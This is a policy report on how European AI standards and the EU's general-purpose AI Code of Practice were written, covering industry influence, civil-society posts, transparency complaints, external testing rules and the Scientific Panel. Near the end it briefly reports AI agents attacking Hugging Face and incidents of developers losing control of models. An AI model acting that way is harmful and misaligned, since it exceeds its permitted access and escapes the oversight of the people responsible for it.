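Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that scores job applicants. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards body, because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

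Until then, harmonised standards had dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, and it is much harder to write a test for discrimination than for flammability. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, admits that standards bodies tend to prescribe a process rather than an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warns that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system.

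### Is the committee mostly industry?

By December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory had found 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29, about a fifth, had other backgrounds.

The committee's own figures are very different. In March 2025 its inclusiveness group sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The European Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't tell how many experts answered or how large civil society's share was.

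The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the committee's majority includes ministries and universities, so civil society could still be 9% of the total. The two counts also covered different people. The campaigners searched LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, added people whom others described as members, and could not confirm every name. In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the campaigners' sample covered at most about 70% of them.

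Consultants have an obvious reason to mention the committee online because they sell their expertise, while a civil servant has little to gain. Corporate Europe Observatory nonetheless sees no reason to think that some kinds of members are more likely than others to mention it. The questionnaire may have had the opposite bias from the online mentions, since people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to fill in a form about it.

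Consultants may explain much of the difference. If the committee counts all 29 people with other backgrounds as non-business, that side has 65 of the sample's 143 people. If only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves "independent" on a questionnaire, the non-business side would rise to 72, a narrow majority.

Nobody can say which description of the consultants is right, because consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Some experts interviewed for *Bias baked in* believe large companies pay consultants to join the national standards bodies of countries where the companies have no office.

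The Commission has described the committee in both ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of technical work. A year later it cited the questionnaire. The membership may have changed in between, but it is at least as likely that participants were categorized differently.

Membership counts also do not show who does the work or who coordinates with whom. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, while most European companies had one person. An anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend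 each other's comments when they worked for the same company.

Better figures exist for some of the national mirror committees, which decide how countries vote, because a few standards bodies publish who sits on them. Industry has more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society has 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. The Dutch committee includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. The claim that business dominates is therefore well supported for these national committees but uncertain for JTC 21 itself, although public-interest groups are a small minority on every available count.

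### The posts that small groups hold

Despite their small numbers, groups outside the large companies hold several posts in JTC 21.

| Post | Holder | Route | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor of the working group on risk and quality management | SBS | Annex III access, then appointment | Chairs the discussion and judges when experts agree |
| Leaders of the inclusiveness group | ETUC and ANEC | SBS and ETUC proposed the group | None directly |
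| Co-leader of the risk management standard | SaferAI employee | National delegation | Manages the draft on the group's instructions |
| Editor for quality management | Microsoft employee | Had edited the ISO/IEC standard on the subject | Words the draft on the group's instructions |
| Heads of at least three national delegations | Microsoft employees | National standards bodies | Present their country's position |

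SBS, which represents small firms, has the strongest position. It convenes the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (how a company checks and shows that its system meets the law). As an Annex III organisation, SBS could join without a national body's nomination. It still needed the committee's agreement to become convenor, and it has no vote there, so it must have been acceptable to national delegations in which industry is strong. The convenor can't dictate a clause, but it decides how long to discuss an objection and when to treat it as settled, which matters a great deal to an expert who is alone in raising it.

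**ETUC and ANEC** lead the inclusiveness group. SBS and ETUC, the trade unions' organisation, proposed it, and JTC 21 created it in January 2023, several months before the Commission asked for any standards. An ETUC representative has led it from the start, and a representative of ANEC, the consumers' organisation, later became co-chair. ETUC got to lead work it had proposed, as 5Rights did at IEEE. The group meets monthly, sent out the questionnaire and produces a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. Its suggestions for making the process more inclusive are also on the closed platform.

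The main value to ETUC and ANEC of leading this group may be contact with the Commission officials who take part in its meetings. These officials come from the part of the Commission that will later judge whether the finished standards are good enough to cite. A union expert who knows them can explain a problem before it becomes a formal dispute. Leading the group does not give ETUC or ANEC control over any draft.

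SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. One of its employees appears to co-lead the risk management standard, having joined through a national delegation. CEN and CENELEC don't publish participants' affiliations, so this can't be checked against an official list. SaferAI is not an Annex III organisation, so it could not join directly. Any group can take the same route if it can persuade a mirror committee to nominate its expert.

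Among the small groups, SaferAI has the post closest to the drafting of the text, but that post depends on a national body, whose delegation could nominate someone else. SBS, by contrast, has a right to take part under EU law.

Small groups probably got these posts partly because few people want to do the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write standards, although such committees may officially have more than a hundred members. An expert who reads every draft and volunteers to edit one is therefore useful to everyone, including people who disagree with her employer. Companies also benefit from this shortage. Microsoft, for example, has three heads of delegation.

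Those heads of delegation have to present the position that their national committee agreed on, but they can still affect how others receive it. "The real influence is in how you say things", one JTC 21 expert said, explaining that a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object. Microsoft hosted a full committee meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, just before the EU adopted the AI Act, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university.

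### Is a small-business body part of civil society?

In its standardisation request, the Commission lists small firms separately from societal groups, asking CEN and CENELEC to report on the participation of stakeholders "including small and medium-sized enterprises and societal stakeholders". SBS represents businesses, some of which make or sell the products that the standards cover. It is a publicly funded industry body in the ordinary sense of the term, and it would be a mistake to count its convenorship as a victory for civil society.

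It can still be a useful ally. Large companies that sell worldwide want European standards to match international ones so that they can do the work once. Shrishak points out that this matters much less to small firms, which often sell in only a few countries. Small firms and campaigners are also both at a disadvantage when a few multinationals can send people to every meeting, which led SBS and ETUC to propose the inclusiveness group together.

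A costly safety requirement would strain the alliance more. Trade unions would welcome a rule that developers must test a recruitment tool separately on older applicants, disabled applicants and several ethnic groups, but a company with eight employees might have no way to get the data. SBS would have reason to ask for a cheaper test or an exemption, and so would the large companies. Without SBS, public-interest groups would have only the inclusiveness group and SaferAI's place on one standard among the posts listed above.

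### Grants and workload

The EU pays all four Annex III organisations to take part in standards work. According to the European Commission, the average annual amounts are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, which represents trade unions. AI is only part of the work this money covers, which also includes standards for products such as lifts and lawnmowers.

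An official evaluation published in June 2025 concluded that EU funding mostly offsets what these organisations spend on standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Both can be right, because the evaluation compared the grants with the work the organisations actually do, not with what they would need to match a company with staff in several national delegations. Even the Commission accepts that long projects and the cost of attending remain obstacles.

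The four organisations have chosen different levels of involvement in AI standards. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and in April 2025 it started its own task force on AI and consumers. ETUC is active in several groups. ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems only to monitor the work. This may be sensible, since it has limited staff and standards on risk and discrimination are not closely related to its main concerns.

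Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that collecting everyone's feedback while attending the meetings was "a full-time job". Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A person from another non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents, which is more than three times the length of a 12-week public enquiry. Some of the other participants had been doing this work for twenty years and knew the rules thoroughly.

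These accounts come from a campaign group's interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymous. The group has a firm view of the subject, and its article includes almost nobody who speaks for the large technology companies. The complaints about workload are still easy to believe, partly because the chair, Hallensleben, also said that large corporations typically have more resources even when non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

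Groups outside Annex III can't get the annual operating grants. Such groups active in JTC 21 include 5Rights, Equinet (a network of the public bodies that promote equality) and Algorithm Audit (a Dutch non-profit that examines automated decisions). The Commission has paid for some individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme, and it has offered project grants to recruit people from civil society, universities and small firms. An AI safety group that wants a permanent presence would probably need a donor willing to pay for several years of meetings.

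### Did they change the text?

The best-documented dispute concerned quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system to ensure they follow the law. ISO and IEC had just published a standard that looked suitable, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. Large American companies pushed JTC 21 to use it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

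Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was about organisations, while the AI Act is about products. They also objected to the standard's idea of risk. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation applying the standard, while the AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects one in ten qualified women. Under the organisational definition, the company might weigh the chance of a lawsuit and some bad publicity against the money it saves on recruiters, and could reasonably conclude that the risk is small. Under the AI Act's definition, the harm is to the rejected women, and the company's savings do not reduce it. An expert who worked in both committees said that the international definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights.

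The critics largely succeeded. JTC 21 agreed to start a new project and go through the subject line by line, using the international text only where it fitted the law. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay suited companies that preferred to keep the subject at ISO and IEC, where public-interest groups hardly take part.

It is much harder to show that SBS, ETUC, ANEC or SaferAI caused this result. The Commission had itself examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in its approach to risk. Once the Commission had made clear that it would not give the standard legal effect, adopting it unchanged would have been futile. The Commission's view alone could explain the outcome, unless the groups had persuaded its officials first, and no published document shows that they did.

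Commission officials have more influence on these drafts than their formal role suggests. Seven are registered with JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether anyone could repeat the tests. The checklist is public, so a small group can phrase its objections using the criteria the Commission will apply to the standard.

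Confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from finding out who asked for individual clauses in the risk management and quality management drafts. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved, and under a code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said what or for whom they work. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a standard to their national standards body. Anyone who joins such a body can ask to see the drafts but may not publish what each expert requested.

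The civil society experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believe they are improving the protection of fundamental rights. They may well be right, since an active minority can affect what a working group agrees on. But this is their own assessment, and Dornier preferred to wait for the votes before saying whether the wider participation had made a difference.

A group could perhaps prove its influence without breaking the rules. The copyright policy of CEN and CENELEC lets contributors keep using their own contributions, as long as this does not harm the use of the joint work. A group therefore seems free to publish its proposed wording with a date. Anyone could then compare that wording with the standard once it is published.

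Shrishak said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and that companies with an existing internal policy can submit it and shape the text from the start. More than a third of the standards under development in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. Company employees had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a listed editor. SaferAI or 5Rights could also shape the starting text by bringing their own draft.

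### Skipping the last vote

By autumn 2025 the standards were late. The European Commission told CEN and CENELEC that it was concerned, and considered issuing its own guidance to fill the gap. In October 2025 the two bodies decided that some of the AI standards could skip the final vote and be published after a successful enquiry. Normally a draft can skip that vote only if the committee accepts no technical changes after the enquiry.

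The final vote is a yes or no on a finished text, so skipping it does not deprive small groups of a chance to propose wording. But without the threat of a no vote, the experts have less reason to satisfy a country whose comment they reject. Annex III organisations also lose the second of their two chances to file a formal Opinion.

On the other hand, the change gives more weight to the working group, where small groups have seats and in one case the chair. National delegations, where industry is strongest, lose a vote. A coalition with a convenor and a project leader might therefore gain from the faster procedure, while one that relied on friendly countries to block a bad text would lose. Both would now have to put most of their effort into the enquiry.

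The quality management standard was the first to complete the process. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in autumn 2026 as EN 18286:2026, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a digest from the law firm Arthur Cox. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to conform with Article 17. This presumption does not cover risk management, which comes under a different article and whose separate standard was still a draft.

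EN 18286 settles the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, since a company that follows only the international standard gets no presumption of conformity with that article. Critics of the new standard still have one formal remedy. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A campaign group can't file an objection itself, but it needs to convince only one government to file one.

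### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no post in JTC 21, tried from outside to change how the committee works. It sent the Commission questions in December 2024 and met officials in January 2025. In May it asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS convenes. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the European Ombudsman's case file, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

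The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over defective building material, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body writes it, and that the Commission must monitor that body's work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which the standards bodies sell. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law.

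The campaigners argued that if the finished standards are law, the rule of law should also apply to how people write them. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. They proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which must disclose their members and avoid conflicts of interest.

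In January 2025, the European Commission denied responsibility for what CEN and CENELEC write or how they write it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with what the Court had said about monitoring. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of the members' names and affiliations.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said that the campaigners had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. It now recognised that it had a "central role" before, during and after the development of a standard. It rejected nearly all of the demands, however, and gave several reasons:

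- **Legal status.** A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not cover them.
- **Commercial interests.** Publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC, and EU rules on access to documents then require the Commission to refuse.
- **No documents.** The department in charge did not hold the minutes or any list of the experts' employers. The platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.
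- **Conflicts of interest.** The rules for expert groups would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their knowledge.
- **Other safeguards.** Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, the Commission checks the result, and governments and the Parliament can object.

The argument about legal status is probably the strongest. The Court ruled on finished standards, and Anjinho herself accepts that it did not decide whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. But someone who wants to change a standard gains little from a right to read it only after it has been cited. The enquiry comes earlier, but only once the draft is complete.

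The argument about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to copy all the rules for expert groups, but it does not explain why the public can't know where the experts work. A Microsoft employee could stay on the committee and be listed as a Microsoft employee. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish such information about their own AI committees and still find members. Publishing minutes and drafts might reduce sales of standards, but it is not obvious how a list of employers would.

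The Commission also noted that the campaigners had not asked it to reconsider its refusal to release the documents. They would have had to do so before going to court, where a judge could have ruled on drafts and minutes. An Ombudsman's inquiry is free and requires no lawyer, but her conclusions are not binding.

On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She was satisfied that the Commission had explained how it monitors the work and what it had done to include more groups. Transparency remained a problem, and she wanted her staff to meet Commission officials by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission can legally demand more transparency from the standards bodies. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent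 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The complaint has changed what the Commission says about its role. The Commission first denied responsibility for how the standards bodies work, but within 13 months, in answer to a question the campaigners had prompted, it claimed a central role in overseeing them. It also had to publish how many of its officials attend meetings, what grants it pays and why it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, and other groups can now use these facts. The complaint has not made any working group's minutes public or changed any clause in a standard.

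Legislation could bring a more lasting change. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation (summarised in Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts*, 2026). It is meant to cut the average time for writing a standard from around six years to four, help small firms take part, increase transparency and make some of the standards cited in EU law free to read. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Campaigners who can't vote in JTC 21 can ask members of the Parliament to add a requirement to publish experts' affiliations.

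## How have AI safety groups entered other rule-making on advanced AI?

JTC 21's standards cover AI with a particular use. AI safety groups worry more about the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, because someone might use one to build a weapon or its developers might lose control of it. Apart from SaferAI's post on the risk management standard, these groups have done most of their work outside the standards bodies. People in AI safety have helped write the EU's code for general-purpose models and joined a panel that advises on enforcement, and several groups have campaigned for an international treaty.

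### Getting general-purpose AI into the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by their intended use and did not mention general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked legislators that year to add it. In November 2021, a draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, introduced the term, but mainly to exempt developers of general-purpose AI from most duties. A May 2022 Council draft instead gave these developers some duties.

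The timing suggests that FLI helped set the agenda, although the first result was nearly the opposite of what it wanted. It is harder to credit FLI with the final rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, argues that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 put the subject "squarely on the political agenda". Legislators then had plenty of reasons to regulate these models without hearing from FLI.

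In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators cut back most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The remaining duties apply mainly to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI entered the Act so late that its provisions remained relatively underspecified. This left the code's drafters with a lot to decide.

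FLI also runs a website that explains the Act and a free newsletter about it, which reached its 115th issue in November 2026. Both are useful to people who may not share FLI's views. Supplying information probably helps FLI get access to officials, as it did for many of the NGOs in Tallberg and colleagues' survey.

### Independent drafters

The Commission's AI Office was responsible for the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the office first planned to work in private. After public and political pressure, it opened the process to outsiders and appointed independent experts to lead the drafting.

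Any independent expert could apply. The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups based on expertise, experience and a balance of gender and nationality, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They could not have financial interests in the outcome. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter and are named on the cover of the final text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)).

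Several of the nine had worked on risks from advanced AI for years. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had warned publicly that humans could lose control of AI and had chaired an international scientific report on AI safety. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Daniel Privitera had founded the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI risk.

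These experts had more control over their text than an editor in JTC 21 has. They had to consider everyone's comments, but the participants never voted. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, only had to decide whether the finished Code was adequate.

The chairs did not represent their employers, and nobody has shown that any organisation told them what to write. Their appointment was still a gain for the AI safety field if individuals count as part of an advocacy coalition, as Bengio's public campaigning suggests they should. The AI Office would have needed experts on systemic risk in any case, and many of the people who had studied it came from this small field.

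### A thousand participants and a separate door for developers

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary in September 2024, according to the European Commission. Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks (European Commission, 2024). The AI Office received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The meetings gave participants little chance to argue with anyone. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They sent in questions beforehand and voted on them, and the organisers normally considered the ten most popular. A European writers' organisation could not get a full list of participants, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

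Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend all this and were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it did not. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

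*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that, near the end, a few leading American companies also got to see the latest version of the text when others could not. Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that advises on AI governance, so he had a stake in the dispute. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. The others did heavily outnumber the developers, but they did not have more access.

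Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Some groups thought their presence only made the process look fair, and Reporters Without Borders withdrew. Others stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

### Outside testing, from the first draft to the last

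One of the most disputed provisions in the safety chapter was about who tests a model before its release. The AI Act mentions independent external testing only in its preamble, as something to use "as appropriate". The Code's drafters made it the default, then argued with companies for eight months about the exceptions.

| Version | Duty before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office or other outside evaluators | None listed, but nothing defined "sufficient" |
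| Second draft, December 2024 | Outside assessors carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment | The company shows that the model adds no risk and has the expertise to assess it, or a good-faith search finds no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment | Harder for companies to exempt themselves |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Independent outside evaluators assess the model, with deep access to it | The model is already proven comparably safe, or reasonable efforts find no evaluator |

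The first draft, published by the European Commission, asked participants, among other things, when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. According to the drafters' notes in the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some participants wanted stricter rules and others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Companies argued that there were still few qualified testers and feared that outside testing would become a system of pre-approval.

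The drafters responded by adding exceptions. They also made clear that a company could disagree with its outside assessors and release the model anyway, as long as it reported the disagreement to the AI Office.

The third draft disappointed many civil society groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first version, but welcomed the provision on outside assessment because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

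A developer whose model finds security flaws better than anything on the market would need outside testers under both the second draft and the final Code. If its model were only as good as a competitor's, the second draft would still have required outside help with any risk the company lacked the expertise or information to assess, such as one that involves classified material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final Code exempts the company once it has proved that its model is comparably safe. This exemption mostly helps developers that are behind the leaders, so the rule still covers the models that worry safety groups most.

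Under the final Code, evaluators should also be able to examine a model's internal calculations and use a version with the fewest safety measures, where adequate testing needs it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, published in March 2025, had urged the drafters to include this kind of access. But the third draft, published the same month, already emphasised it, so the drafters probably did not get the idea from the paper. The paper may have helped them keep it when companies objected.

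Safety groups got most of the mandatory outside testing they wanted. The drafters' notes identify participants only by type, so they do not show whether any one group's comment made the difference. They do show that companies opposed the rule and the drafters kept it, which is better evidence of the drafters' influence than of the groups'. The companies' earlier promises also helped, since the first draft drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some developers were also already letting outsiders test their models.

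After the drafting ended, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a sample safety framework that companies could adapt to comply with the Code, and put it in the public domain (METR, 2025). An earlier version had followed the Code's third draft, so companies could start work before the Code was final. Any developer that copies the sample will be using METR's wording, even if METR did not change the Code's text.

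### Why did loss of control stay on the list when discrimination did not?

The Code also lists the risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated research into loss of control, which it called "loss of human oversight". The third moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies need to consider only in some circumstances. The final Code requires every signatory to the chapter to assess four risks, including loss of control.

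Google and Microsoft had asked governments, in identical words, to make the risk of discrimination optional, and the Code's drafters did so. The shared wording shows that the companies coordinated, but it does not prove that they caused the change, because the drafters may have thought that other parts of the AI Act already dealt with discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern" about the loophole, but the drafters did not restore discrimination to the mandatory list. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, was more satisfied. It thought that the drafters had listened to feedback and that the Code covered more kinds of risk, including some to fundamental rights.

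AI safety researchers had several advantages over the rights groups. Some of them were drafting the chapter, while the rights groups were submitting questions through an app. The drafters chose risks partly by whether major international documents recognised them, and one document they named was the interim version of the scientific report that Bengio had chaired. Developers also had less reason to resist testing for loss of control, since some already did it and said publicly that the risk worried them. Testing for discrimination would have affected far more ordinary uses of their products.

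### Who signed?

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The AI Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in some other way.

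Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that EU officials gave companies this leverage by treating signatures as the measure of the Code's success. The Commission could instead have given the Code general validity without the companies' consent. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so at least one of their critics also thought the drafters needed their support.

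The AI safety field's success with the Code may be temporary, despite the signatures. CSIS expects the Code to apply only until European standards for general-purpose models are ready. National standards bodies would vote on those standards, and the safety researchers who wrote the Code would have no special role.

### Seats on the Scientific Panel

The AI Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission took applications in summer 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. Three of the nine people who wrote the Code's safety chapter are members: Anderljung, Bengio and Matthias Samwald. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, are also members. Both organisations study the safety of advanced models.

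The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. According to the European Commission, the members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge and earlier ran its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to humanity's survival. Moës has led The Future Society.

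The panel has two formal powers that an ordinary advisory group lacks, explained in Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026):

- **Qualified alert.** A simple majority, 31 of 60 members, can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It may also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties.
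- **Request for information.** A third of the members, 20 of 60, can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office may refuse.

The panel cannot fine a company or take a model off the market. The Commission would still find an alert difficult to ignore, because its own appointees would have put a specific concern about a specific model in writing. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor new models, and on AI that improves itself. The Commission's account of the panel, last updated in November, mentions no alert.

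Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so an organisation does not gain a seat when one of its staff joins. Members must not take instructions and have to publish their interests. They also can't work for a model developer or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. That rule could be a problem for safety researchers who test models for a living, since developers often pay for the tests. At least 80% of members must be nationals of the EU or its close partners, so the many safety researchers based in Britain and America compete for at most 12 places.

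### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is larger and has less power. It has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). It advises the Commission and the AI Board but cannot issue alerts. However, the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the forum when it prepares a request for AI standards or writes its own common specifications, so groups without a seat in JTC 21 could use the forum to comment on what the committee's next mandate should cover.

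On 16 November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. Civil society therefore has a guaranteed place in the forum's leadership, which it lacks in JTC 21, but Lázaro Cabrera works mainly on fundamental rights. AI safety groups that want the forum to take up loss of control will have to persuade her and the other members that the issue deserves their time.

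### Calls for a treaty

The safety groups have had much less success outside the EU. In September 2025, as governments met for the UN General Assembly, The Future Society and two research centres, CeSIA in France and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, launched a call for "red lines" on AI. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. It gave examples, such as giving AI control over nuclear weapons, but left the list to governments. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates.

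Other groups did write treaty text. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic unless governments stop it, published a complete draft agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of powerful models and tracks the chips needed to train them. No government is known to have proposed this or any other safety group's draft treaty in a negotiation.

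The AI groups have published their drafts without a government willing to submit them, whereas Vanuatu submitted the small island states' insurance clause.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to carry out a plan that governments had agreed in 2024. The red lines call did not prompt this, as it came out a month later. The panel's 40 experts summarise research and are not allowed to prescribe policy. The dialogue is a place for governments and others to talk. Either body might help put a treaty on the agenda, though they have no mandate to write one.

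### Was it the campaigners or the incidents?

In November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hoped for a better response from Washington after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She cited the attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason, because such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The EU's plan is for talks, and there is no published text to compare with the groups' drafts.

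The same month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to enforce the AI Act and the Code in full, check developers' claims independently, and support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body proposed by Canada. Nothing in the letter suggests that Canada got the idea from these groups.

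The hack took place in July 2026, a year after the Commission published the Code and six weeks after it appointed the Scientific Panel. So the incidents can't explain why the Code covers loss of control or why so many safety researchers are on the panel. A much better explanation is that researchers had worked on these risks for years and applied for the posts.

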